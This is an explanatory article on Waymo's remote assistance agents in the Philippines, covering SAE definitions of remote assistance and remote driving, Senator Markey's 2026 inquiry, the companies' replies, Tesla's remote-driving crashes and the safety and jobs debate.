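# Waymo's remote assistance workers in the Philippines

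## How driverless taxis get help from people at a distance

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, keeps people on duty around the clock to advise its cars when the software has trouble with a street. On 4 February 2026, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee that some of these people work in the Philippines. Critics argue that distance, foreign driving licences and foreign law all add risk. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, makes their case most fully. Waymo replies that the workers only give advice and that the car drives itself throughout.

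A driverless taxi uses cameras and other sensors to detect what is around it, and software to decide how to steer, brake and accelerate. In February 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 such cars and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The software handles most situations but may need help with unusual ones, such as cones in a strange pattern, a lorry across a narrow road, or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way. The car can then stop and wait for somebody to fetch it, which is slow and blocks the road, or it can send a question to a remote worker. Every large American operator has such workers, but operators differ over how much the workers may do.

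### Where advice ends and driving begins

Engineers take their vocabulary for driving automation from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. SAE, a society of vehicle engineers, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. Waymo calls its ADS the Waymo Driver.

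The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. SAE divides it into steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time.

SAE defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person at a distance gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. The ADS continues to perform the whole dynamic driving task while the person helps. SAE gives two examples. In the first, a car stops for an object that looks too large to drive over, and the assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The assistant contributes much more in the second, where the car cannot get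 round unannounced roadworks and the assistant supplies a new pathway, which the car then drives by itself.

Remote driving means performing part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time, including braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear. Unlike a remote assistant, a remote driver has the authority to overrule the automated driving system (ADS) on steering and speed. Physical distance hardly matters to the definition. SAE counts someone who stands beside a car and holds down a button on the key fob while it parks itself as a remote driver, because that person is watching for hazards, such as a dog running behind the car. A police officer who tells traffic over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver, even though the announcement changes what the car does.

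SAE added both terms only in its 2021 revision. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, the committee's chair called this one of the thorniest issues it had tackled. The chair gave the example of a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The car signals an operations centre, where someone may steer it past with a joystick, using its cameras, or send instructions and let it make the pass by itself. The street and route could be the same in both cases, but in the printed answer the chair put the joystick car at Level 3 and the instructed car at Level 4. On SAE's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5, a Level 3 system relies on a person who stands ready to take over, whereas a Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal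 risk condition by itself, meaning a stable, stopped state, such as parked at the roadside.

Two years later the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme under SAE, turned the definition into working guidance. Its best practice on remote assistance (AVSC, 2023) calls the conditions that prompt a car to request help "triggers", and describes the help as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle. The companies that now cite this document in their defence helped write it. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Markey that Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, had "led the charge" for clear definitions. The best practice is not binding, and SAE describes the use of J3016 as entirely voluntary. SAE also warns that words such as "driver" and "operator" may have different meanings in law.

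In the consortium's process, the vehicle collects data, a trigger prompts a request, and the assistant responds. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* goes through an example with the consortium's director, Darcyne Foldenauer. Construction machinery blocks a lane, and road crews have sprayed temporary lines that lead onto the shoulder. The automated driving system can follow the lines, but cars aren't normally allowed to drive there, so it requests confirmation first. The assistant looks at the camera images and confirms.

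Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, welcomed the document in the same article. He said that because the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safety, frequent calls for help are a problem of cost, not danger. The danger is a car that fails to call when it should and is "driving confused without realizing it". He is less satisfied with how Waymo has used the distinction, and argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that supplying even one additional input can be enough to make a person a driver. SAE's text gives his objection some support, since it lists manoeuvre planning as part of the dynamic driving task but treats a person who supplies a path round roadworks as only an assistant.

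### One request from start to finish

Waymo has described its remote assistance in most detail in a public explainer, *Fleet response* (2024), and in a letter to Markey that Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, signed on 17 February 2026. *Fleet response* compares the service to phoning a friend. Both documents are Waymo's own accounts, although McNamara reported that TÜV SÜD, a certification firm, audited the programme in 2025 and found that it followed the AVSC best practice.

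Suppose a Waymo car approaches a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. Its automated driving system (ADS) detects the cones but may be unable to tell which lane they close. The system sends a request for help and continues analysing the scene while the car keeps driving, slows or stops.

A request does not always mean that the car is stuck. According to McNamara, the ADS contacts an agent when more context might help, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". This is broader than SAE's definition, which describes a situation the system "cannot manage", and it makes it harder to use the number of requests to measure how often the software fails.

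Waymo's system next looks for a free agent who is trained and certified for that kind of request. Each agent's account gives access only to the tools for which that agent has passed the tests. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car detects around it. The agent can also rewind the video, which matters because the agent has not been following this car and has to work out within seconds how the scene came about.

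Agents mostly answer questions sent by the car's automated driving system (ADS), such as which lane a set of cones closes. Waymo explained in 2024 that an agent can influence the route more or less directly. The agent can mark a lane as closed and leave the ADS to plan around it, request that the car use a particular lane or, in the most complex scenes, propose a path for the ADS to evaluate.

The ADS on board then checks the answer against current sensor data, and follows, delays or refuses the advice. Even after receiving an answer, the car may stop if it calculates that stopping is safest. It can often set off again by itself; otherwise Waymo sends a roadside crew to retrieve it. McNamara wrote that Waymo tests the refusal of unsafe paths in every software release, though this doesn't establish how reliably the check catches bad advice on real streets.

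Once the car has moved on, the agent returns to what Waymo calls the work assignment pool, and the next request may come from any other car. The average time from request to answer, including transmission and the agent's thinking, is "a matter of seconds". Markey had compared the agents to aircraft dispatchers. McNamara, a former naval aviator, rejected the comparison, saying that dispatchers follow a flight from beginning to end, while Waymo's agents watch no car continuously. Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, so continuous monitoring would require each agent to watch more than forty cars at once.

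McNamara said the ADS resolves "a vast majority" of requests before an agent replies, but gave no figure. For example, a delivery van blocking the lane may drive off, or the car may get a better view as it creeps forward. Measuring how much human judgement goes into the driving therefore requires counting the answers people give rather than the requests cars send. Waymo has published neither number.

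Remote assistance takes seconds, so it can only help with questions that can wait. A car that is about to hit something has no time to consult anyone, and McNamara accordingly wrote that the ADS alone handles braking and evasive action. Waiting can also hold up traffic. During a power cut in San Francisco that knocked out the traffic signals, Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on autonomously, but the company acknowledged to California's regulator that cars stopped at junctions without working signals had added to the congestion.

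### From dirty seats to a path round a lorry

The agents' tasks vary in difficulty. The simplest include checking whether anyone is still in the car or whether the last passengers left it dirty. Harder ones involve interpreting a scene, such as traffic cones or a street where an emergency vehicle is at work. Drawing a path around an obstacle is among the hardest tasks Waymo describes.

Waymo has not said what share of its requests falls into each of these kinds. Motional, a competitor that runs its remote centre in Las Vegas, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022, and that the share had fallen to about 6 per cent after it improved its software. These figures are proportions, so they do not show whether Motional's cars now ask for help less often overall.

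Waymo's best illustration of an agent drawing a path is a video in its 2024 explainer, which fits McNamara's description. A truck needs room to get through a blocked, narrow street. Waymo's cars do not normally drive across private driveways, but the agent proposes a path that uses one to clear the street. The ADS has detected a cyclist who will shortly be in the way, so it waits until the road is clear before backing the car up to make space. The agent then proposes that the car rejoin the road, and it does so and continues its trip.

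In this clip, the agent judges that using a driveway is reasonable in this case, and the ADS decides when it is safe to move. The car would still have waited if the agent had overlooked the cyclist or if the agent's video had lagged. Waymo relies on this behaviour when it says that it does not use remote drivers.

A cyclist is also the easiest kind of case for the car to get right, because its sensors can detect one without anybody's help. The car requests help when its software cannot tell with confidence whether, for example, a lane is closed or a sign applies, so it has less information of its own for catching a wrong answer. Waymo chose the clip to show the system working, and one success with a cyclist is weak evidence that the car would catch wrong answers to such questions.

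### The Event Response Team and the 2 mph tool

Waymo's most senior and experienced agents, all of them in the United States, form a separate Event Response Team. They respond to collisions, talk to the police and to riders, arrange towing and collect the data that Waymo must report to regulators. They are not responsible for preventing crashes, and after a collision the automated driving system should pull over whether or not an agent confirms that one has happened.

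Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a case in Austin in which a police officer at the scene of a shooting needed to move a Waymo car. He got into the front seat after about 30 seconds. While in contact with the company, he then took nearly a minute to disengage the automated driving system and drive the car himself into a nearby parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes.

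McNamara told Markey that agents abroad do not handle the most complex emergencies, but he did not say which of the remaining tasks are done in which country. An agent in the Philippines may therefore be doing anything from checking whether a car is clean to, possibly, drawing a path for it.

The team also has a tool that comes closer to driving than anything else Waymo has described. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, where other traffic could hit it, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move out of the lane. The car then moves forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. McNamara wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training as of February 2026. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, Interaksyon's Philippine news report on the letter, noted that only the Event Response Team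 could move a stopped car.

McNamara listed the tool under the question of whether Waymo ever lets people drive its cars remotely, and said that Waymo "has not used remote driving". Under SAE's definitions, whether using the tool counts as remote driving would depend on who watches for obstacles during those few metres and whether the ADS can refuse the prompt. McNamara's description addressed neither point. Telling a stationary car to go forward at a set angle involves more control than answering a question about cones, but much less than steering it through traffic. The matter is secondary to the dispute over the Philippines because the tool is reserved for American staff.

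### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, gives its remote staff more control than Waymo does. Like Waymo's, they can advise the car and change its path. They can also move it a short distance forwards or backwards, lock and unlock its doors, reboot its systems and change its destination. If all of this fails, they may take direct control and drive the car.

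In a letter to Markey dated 26 March 2026, Karen Steakley, Tesla's director of public policy, wrote that staff may take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the ADS grants access, and may drive it at no more than 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter she wrote, more strictly, that the car must be stationary when they start. She called direct control a last resort for rare cases, used to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. Waymo gives much the same reason for its own tool, but its agent only sets off a short, slow movement at a fixed angle. Tesla's operator controls the car directly, which counts as remote driving in SAE's terms.

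Remote driving has gone wrong several times. In July 2026 Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that one of Tesla's latest crash filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, was formally classified as a remote operator collision. By mid-October Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, counted five crashes with a remote operator in control. The data consist of crash reports, which leave out takeovers that went smoothly, so Lambert's observation that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision carries less weight than it seems to. The five crashes show that a low speed limit and a trained operator are not enough to make remote driving safe, but they do not give a crash rate. They are also no evidence about remote assistance, in which nobody steers the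 car from a distance.

The other five companies that Markey questioned (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox) told him that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles. Tesla is the only one of the seven that describes remote driving as part of its service, and it does all of that work from Texas and California. Waymo is the only one with agents overseas, and the industry's definitions class the work they do as advice.

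## What Waymo disclosed in February 2026

Waymo explained its overseas staffing in Peña's answers to Markey at a Senate hearing on 4 February and in a ten-page letter from McNamara on 17 February. The company had already described its remote assistants in its 2024 explainer, and Reuters had published an anonymous former assistant's account in 2021. The assistants' location was less clear, and on 3 February Markey listed it among the facts that companies had not disclosed. After Peña named the Philippines, Koopman wrote of having "confirmation" that some assistants were overseas, which suggests that people in the field had suspected it.

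### Fourteen questions for seven companies

Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts who sits on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote on 3 February to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office announced the letters the same day in a press release, *Senator Markey Opens Investigation into Autonomous Vehicle Companies* (2026). In the letter to Waymo's two chief executives, Markey (2026) asked for written answers by 17 February.

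Eleven of the fourteen questions were about the remote operation. Markey asked what the assistants may do, whether they ever drive, how often cars request their help and how often their input changes the car's plan. He asked for the number of assistants at each centre, with its city and country, and the average and worst delays. He also asked about licences, background checks, sobriety, cybersecurity and record-keeping. The other three covered training and working hours, internal policies, and every recorded crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part.

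Markey's letter conceded that remote assistants do not directly control steering, braking or acceleration, a point later coverage often omitted. He complained that, in practice, it can be hard to distinguish operating a car from giving its software specific directives. He did not yet know whether any company had assistants abroad, and wrote only that manufacturers "may be relying" on them.

### Markey questions Peña

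Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, had called the hearing to argue for a national safety standard, according to the committee's *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026). Peña testified alongside a Tesla vice president, the head of the industry's trade association and a law professor.

*Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026) is six pages long and does not mention remote assistance. It covers crash rates, the internal board that approves each software update, and nearly 200 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel. It lists mechanics, vehicle technicians, dispatchers and facilities managers among the jobs that driverless fleets create, but not the people who answer requests from the cars.

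He also left remote staff out of his spoken opening, which appears in CNBC's *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026). He said that "fully autonomous" means no human is behind the wheel. This was accurate, but the senators could learn nothing from it about remote staff, since a car that has just taken advice from someone in the Philippines also has no human behind the wheel.

Markey questioned Peña almost an hour and a half into the video, and Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its* (2026) quotes the exchange most fully. Peña told Markey that the assistants provide guidance and do not drive the vehicles remotely. He said the car asks for help in certain situations but remains in charge of the dynamic driving task, and the human's answer is "just one additional input". When Markey asked whether the human nevertheless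 helps the vehicle through difficult driving scenarios, Peña said yes.

Peña then told Markey that some of these people work in the United States and some abroad. When Markey asked which countries, Peña named the Philippines, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Self-Driving Cars In ‘Difficult Driving Situations’ Are Guided By Random Filipinos Overseas*. "I just don't have that number," Peña replied when Markey asked what percentage worked overseas.

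Markey called the arrangement "completely unacceptable". He said that the workers might see out-of-date information, that the remote link could expose the cars to cyberattack, and that nobody knew whether the workers held American driving licences. He also objected that Waymo was trying to replace taxi and rideshare drivers and was now sending some of the remaining human work abroad.

The missing percentage did Waymo some damage because it looked like evasion. Peña's other answers suggest that he simply didn't know the figure. He had no exact count of Waymo's cars in Los Angeles either, and he twice told senators that the company's arbitration terms were outside his expertise. But Markey had asked Waymo for the staffing numbers in writing the day before, so the company had at least some warning. Markey plainly intended to raise remote operations, although CleanTechnica's *Waymo’s Remote Operations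 Strategy Highlights Why the Philippines is a Critical Hub* (2026) described the debate as surfacing unintentionally at a hearing about crashes and federal oversight.

Koopman was less persuaded by the same answers than Waymo's defenders were. He pointed out that being "in charge" of the driving task is not the same as performing all of it. Peña had denied that the assistants drive remotely, which rules out steering a car from Manila, but he had not said that they perform no part of the driving. Koopman invited readers to send him any written statement from Waymo that its remote assistants are not drivers. In an update to the same post, he added a statement from Waymo's help pages that the company does not operate any of its cars remotely, which he judged to avoid the issue in the same way.

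### How advisers became "remote drivers"

Markey posted a clip of the exchange on X on 5 February. He wrote that he had got Waymo to admit to using people in the Philippines to help guide its cars, and that this "should scare us all" (Shaikh, 2026, *Senator Ed Markey Warns Waymo Is Using People 8,000 Miles Away*). His tone was alarmed, but "help guide" is a fair description of the work.

Other versions were less exact. One widely shared post, which SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) reproduced, reported Peña as saying that the company employs "remote vehicle operators" there. Markey's term was "remote assistance operators". Without the word "assistance", the phrase suggests that the workers operate vehicles from a distance, which Peña had denied.

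The news articles were generally more careful than the posts and headlines. SFist, Blaze Media and the Daily Caller News Foundation all reported Peña's denial of remote driving. The Daily Caller News Foundation still put "Random Filipinos" in its headline, although a Waymo spokesman described background checks, drug tests and training in the article. The story also reached the Oregon legislature, whose files include a printout of Tangermann's (2026) Futurism article, *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*.

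In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) recalled that three people contacted him after the hearing, all with a kind of "gotcha" satisfaction. They thought Peña had admitted something shameful that should change how people see driverless cars.

Waymo spokespeople tried to correct the story. Ethan Teicher told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the agents' role is never to drive the vehicle remotely and that they do not continuously monitor it. He said Waymo has staff overseas because it plans to operate around the world, starting with London and Tokyo later in 2026. Another spokesperson told the news site Decrypt, in an interview quoted by Blaze Media, that the agents generally answer multiple-choice questions from the car and that all driving happens on board.

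"Multiple-choice" describes a question about which lane a set of cones closes, but it less accurately describes an agent drawing a path across a private driveway, as in the video in Waymo's explainer. When People magazine asked about the agents, the spokespeople did not say how many worked in each country, a figure Peña had also lacked.

### Carter asks for an investigation

By mid-February the complaint had support from both parties. In a letter on 16 February, Carter (2026), a Republican in the House of Representatives, asked the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, to investigate companies' use of remote assistants abroad. He cited road safety, national security and passengers' privacy.

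Carter told Duffy that Peña had testified to employing "remote vehicle operators" in the Philippines, the same phrase as in the post on X. He suggested that people there might influence or "directly control" what cars do on American streets. The testimony could fairly be read as describing influence but not direct control, and Carter offered no other evidence of direct control. His one example of harm, a fatal collision involving a commercial driver on a Californian motorway, had nothing to do with remote assistance.

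The Transportation Department said that it would respond to Carter, Interaksyon reported.

### The numbers in McNamara's letter

McNamara answered Markey in a letter on 17 February, the deadline. In *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, Hawkins (2026) treated the letter as a defence against the reaction to the hearing, and McNamara did devote much of it to the difference between advice and driving. The letter also contained the staffing figures.

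McNamara wrote that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any given time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars that drives over four million miles a week. They work in four centres, one each in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities. About half of the agents, including the whole Event Response Team, are in the United States, and the rest are in the Philippines.

The figure of 70 counts only the agents on duty at one moment, so the total workforce must be several times larger. McNamara gave examples of three shifts that together cover the day, which makes 21 shifts a week. If each agent works five of them, keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 70 × 21 ÷ 5, or about 294 agents, before allowing for holidays and illness. Half of them, or roughly 150, would be in the Philippines. Waymo published no headcount, so this is only an estimate.

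It is also unclear whether the even split holds at every hour. Manila is 15 or 16 hours ahead of California, depending on the season, so a company could cover much of the American night with Philippine day shifts. McNamara did not say whether Waymo does this. About 35 is a reasonable estimate of the average number of agents on duty in the Philippines, but the number at 2 a.m. in Phoenix could be quite different.

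McNamara used the small total to answer Markey's point about jobs. He wrote that the number of agents "pales in comparison" with the local work Waymo creates, which he put at hundreds of jobs in the cities it serves, including mechanics, electricians and depot staff. The comparison slightly favors Waymo because it sets only the agents on duty at one moment against whole workforces. The gap would be smaller if it counted all the agents, an estimated 300.

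McNamara went further than Peña had on remote driving. He denied that Waymo had used remote driving "where a human performs the Dynamic Driving Task", and wrote that nobody can start driving one of its cars from a distance. This is close to the written denial Koopman had asked for, but it does not quite settle his objection, because SAE's definition of remote driving also covers performing part of the task, which McNamara did not explicitly address.

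### What Waymo kept confidential

McNamara declined to give the specific information requested in three of the fourteen questions, saying it was confidential business information. Some of his other answers were incomplete, but he did not claim confidentiality for those.

| What Markey asked for | What Waymo gave | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at each centre | About 70 on duty in total, half of them in the Philippines | The number at each centre |
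| Location of each centre | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | The names of the cities |
| Average and worst delay for each centre | Median transmission times for American and overseas centres | Worst cases and separate figures for each centre |
| How often cars ask for help, and how often the answer changes their plan | A statement that requests per mile have fallen | Both rates, as confidential |
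| Crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part | No list of events | The details of any such event, as confidential |
| Internal policies, such as cars per agent and plans for lost connections | A general description | The policies themselves, as confidential |

McNamara's main reason for withholding the information was competition. He argued that disclosing the request rates would give rivals insight into Waymo's engineering progress and growth plans. Disclosing the incidents and internal policies, he said, would also pose a risk to national security. He objected to the form of the inquiry as well, because Markey could publish a letter without any legal protection for its contents, but he offered to keep talking to the senator's office.

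These reasons are stronger for some items than for others. A manual describing what cars do when the connection fails could help an attacker. It is harder to see how a short description of a past crash would. The refusal also matters most for past incidents, because a list of them would show whether an agent's wrong advice had ever contributed to a collision. McNamara pointed out that Waymo does not redact the narratives in the crash reports it files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Those reports are public, but they do not provide a record of near misses.

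Waymo keeps its staffing ratios secret, but the published totals imply an average of forty-odd cars for each agent on duty, or fewer if part of the fleet is parked or charging. Waymo has not disclosed how far the ratio rises at busy times, or at what point it calls in more staff or takes cars off the road.

### How Markey's office built its report

All seven companies replied to the senator, but not all on time, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo and Aurora met the deadline. May Mobility, Motional and Zoox answered on 3 March, and Tesla on 26 March, more than five weeks late. Markey's staff sent the companies further questions and were still exchanging messages with Zoox on 29 March, two days before publishing *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

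Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked every company the same questions and compared their answers on frequency, location, qualifications, delay and the handling of bad advice. The main outside evidence was a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus. The office mentioned no visits to remote centres or technical tests of its own, so the report can establish what the companies told the senator but cannot confirm that their operations work as they described.

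Because the companies answered a common questionnaire, gaps in their answers are easy to see. Markey's office published the seven formal replies alongside the report, so readers can check its summaries against them. The published file omits the follow-up correspondence, which the report cites only by date as its source for the delay figures of Motional, Nuro and Zoox, and for May Mobility's worst case.

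The report relies on Peña's testimony and McNamara's letter for its information on Waymo. It cites no later correspondence, so it adds no staffing figures to those of 17 February. It does add a comparison with the other six companies, and concludes that only Waymo used assistants overseas (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). On the day it was published, Markey also wrote to NHTSA to urge an investigation and announced that he was working on legislation.

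### The operation after February

The figure of 70 agents may soon be out of date because Waymo is growing fast. McNamara expected requests per mile to keep falling and staffing to change as a result, while more cars and more cities would push the total up. He also wrote that Waymo would keep a mix of local and international remote assistance as it expanded abroad, with no indication that it would pull back from the Philippines.

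On 31 March, Markey's office still described the overseas work in the present tense. In May, an unsigned blog post, *When Waymo Stalls Who You Gonna Call?* (2026), quoted a person called Lewis, apparently writing for Waymo, who also used the present tense about "our team in the Philippines". The post is weak evidence, but it suggests that the Philippine centres were still advising cars three months after the hearing.

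## The case for assistance from the Philippines and the case against

Waymo and its critics mostly agree that the Philippine agents advise the cars but do not steer them. They disagree about how much the advice matters, and therefore about whether it matters who gives it and from where.

### Waymo's case

Waymo argues that its cars drive themselves and agents only advise them. A car stays in control while it waits for advice, and it can reject advice that is unsafe. On this reasoning, an agent's location may affect how soon a stopped car gets moving but should have little effect on whether it hits anything.

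If that is right, Waymo can choose locations for reliability. A taxi service that runs around the clock needs staff at every hour and spare capacity when a centre fails. McNamara wrote that if one of the four centres has an outage, the system automatically reassigns its work to another and Waymo can call in more agents. According to CleanTechnica, the two Philippine sites are in separate island groups, Luzon and the Visayas, so that one can keep operating if the other goes down. That account comes from a Manila Times editor who relied on anonymous sources.

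Waymo also expects to need a global workforce. It gave London and Tokyo as its reason for hiring abroad, and has since announced plans for Munich and Singapore. A shared pool could need fewer spare agents than separate national teams, because cities in different time zones are busy at different hours.

Waymo reserves the most complex emergencies for its American Event Response Team, which limits the damage that a mistake abroad could do. Local knowledge helps with much of that team's work, such as talking to the police. It matters less for moving a stranded car with the 2 mph tool, though Waymo may reserve the tool for the team because its members are the most experienced agents. Even so, the restriction is slightly at odds with the claim that location hardly matters.

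The last argument for assistance from the Philippines is Waymo's crash record. Its cars have been driving with this support, and they injure far fewer people than human drivers do.

### What 271 million miles can show

In February 2026 Waymo reported 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. Its newest figures use the same comparison and cover 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, up to the end of June 2026.

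| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (55 fewer) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (841 fewer) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (357 fewer) |

These figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. Injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93 per cent. Waymo takes its crash counts from federally required reports and publishes the data so that other researchers can repeat the analysis.

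The comparison has limits even as a measure of the cars. It leaves out motorways, and the fleet has not yet driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts were also concerned that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. These limits do not come close to accounting for a 95 per cent reduction.

The record also bears on remote assistance, because it would include any case in which a car followed bad advice and hit somebody. Koopman wrote that the real question is whether a robotaxi and its remote assistant together are acceptably safe. For injuries on city streets, the record over 271 million miles is strong evidence in Waymo's favour.

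Waymo's crash data are much weaker evidence about the Philippines, because Waymo breaks them down by city and type of crash but not by agent or centre. The table implies about 183 injury crashes. If wrong advice from overseas had caused 20 of them, that would be a serious problem, yet without those 20 Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would have been 84 per cent instead of 82. Chance could easily move a count of that size by 14 in either direction. The published record would therefore look much the same whether the overseas agents had caused 20 injury crashes or none.

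The record also omits the errors that bad advice seems most likely to cause. Waymo counts a crash only if something touches its vehicle, so the record leaves out cars that block a junction or illegally pass a school bus without hitting anyone.

Waymo could make a far better comparison itself, but it has not published one. It logs every interaction and scores agents on correctness and speed. Each request goes to an available agent with the right certificate, so comparing American and Philippine agents on the same kinds of request at similar hours would be fairly close to an experiment.

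On its safety page, Waymo also credits remote assistance with helping it grow safely. If good advice has helped, the quality of that advice matters, and so does Waymo's choice of who gives it.

### The critics' case

Critics start from Peña's concession that people help the cars through difficult situations. When a car is unsure, an agent's answer may determine what it does next. Koopman gives the example of an agent telling a car the colour of a traffic light. The car operates its own brakes and accelerator, but it is acting on a person's judgement. Koopman thinks this makes the agent a kind of driver, which raises questions about licences, jurisdiction and accountability.

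Markey's office argues that anyone who meaningfully influences a car on American roads, even without driving it, should meet the basic standard for driving there, starting with an American licence. The agents in the Philippines need only a Philippine licence. Location can also affect who oversees the workers. Nuro told Markey that California's motor vehicle department reviews Nuro's California-based assistants and adds them to the company's permits.

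Markey's office says the overseas work creates "unnecessary risks" that none of the other companies take. This argument works even if the risk is small. If six companies can do without overseas agents, Waymo has to explain what the public gains from accepting any added risk.

The other companies' letters support much of this. Zoox has several American centres and can move work between them in an emergency. Tesla's agents in Palo Alto back up those in Austin, and Aurora covers day and night from Texas and Pennsylvania. A company can therefore have several centres and round-the-clock staffing without leaving the country. Even a global company could use agents in the same country as the vehicles they assist. Nuro wrote that the assistants who supervise its vehicles in the United States have always worked there.

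The difference in scale weakens the comparison somewhat. May Mobility has a "relatively small number" of agents, most of whom work from 9.45 a.m. to 6 p.m., while Waymo has to support 3,000 taxis through the night. But Waymo would not have to move many jobs, since by the earlier estimate it employs roughly 150 agents in the Philippines. If an American agent cost $40,000 a year more, a figure chosen only for illustration, replacing all of them would add $6 million a year, or about 29 cents a ride at February's volume.

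Moving the work to the United States could add a risk of fatigue on night shifts. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, some of them overnight. When it is 4 a.m. in Arizona, it is 7 p.m. in Manila, and an agent in Manila may well be more alert. Waymo has not made this argument.

Critics also complain that outsiders must rely too heavily on Waymo's own claims. Waymo says its cars reject unsafe advice, but it kept confidential any incident records that could test this. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

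Waymo can cite TÜV SÜD's audit, which included several days at one of its centres, but McNamara did not say which centre or report any error rates from the audit. The secrecy is a fair complaint, but moving the agents from the Philippines to Michigan would not end it. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help.

### The jobs that remain

Markey objected that Waymo's cars replace taxi and rideshare drivers and that some of the remaining human work then goes abroad. He contrasted this with the arrival of Uber and Lyft, which took work from taxi drivers but kept it in the same cities. "It's another thing when the jobs just go completely overseas," Blaze Media quoted him as saying. Until recently, a taxi driver's work could not move to another country because the driver had to be in the car.

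Aurora, a competitor of Waymo, has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences, as remote assistants. Tesla, another competitor, looks for applicants with ride-hailing or similar experience, and told Markey that the work creates "high-quality American jobs". Remote assistance could thus give some displaced drivers jobs that use their experience, but they cannot take the jobs that are in the Philippines.

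American unions have a broader objection. Two days before the hearing, the Teamsters (2026) called on California's regulator to suspend Waymo's licence indefinitely, after one of its cars struck a child. The union's California leaders accused technology companies of wanting to "replace skilled human labor with AI". In March the Teamsters (2026) announced a joint press conference with a public service union and San Francisco's firefighters, who called for good jobs and safe streets.

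The campaign continued in August, when a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta complained that Waymo was pushing down their pay (Landymore, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*, 2026). Drivers' unions rallied against the company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in October (Petersen, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*, 2026). These objections are to driverless taxis themselves and would apply even if every agent worked in Arizona.

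The number of jobs at stake explains the unions' priorities. If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides would require 5,000 drivers. The estimated 150 jobs in the Philippines are equal to about 3 per cent of that number. The 5,000 figure is only a rough guide, because some of the rides would not have happened without Waymo.

Waymo replies that it creates far more work in American cities than it sends abroad. McNamara wrote of "thousands of jobs" across the country. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that people still rotate the tyres, maintain the cars and run the fleets. Waymo also pays for scholarships for technicians and has helped Bronx Community College set up an automotive technology course.

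Many of these jobs are with other companies. McNamara attributed the local work to Waymo's investment in its "operations partners". Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, introduced an interview with a contractor at Waymo's San Francisco depots by condemning the company's "poor labor practices". Reist's publication is openly hostile to Waymo, and one contractor's account can't represent the whole workforce. Waymo also doesn't address Markey's second point, which is a larger weakness in its reply. It needs mechanics in Phoenix to service its cars there wherever its agents work, so those jobs are no reason to put the agents in the Philippines.

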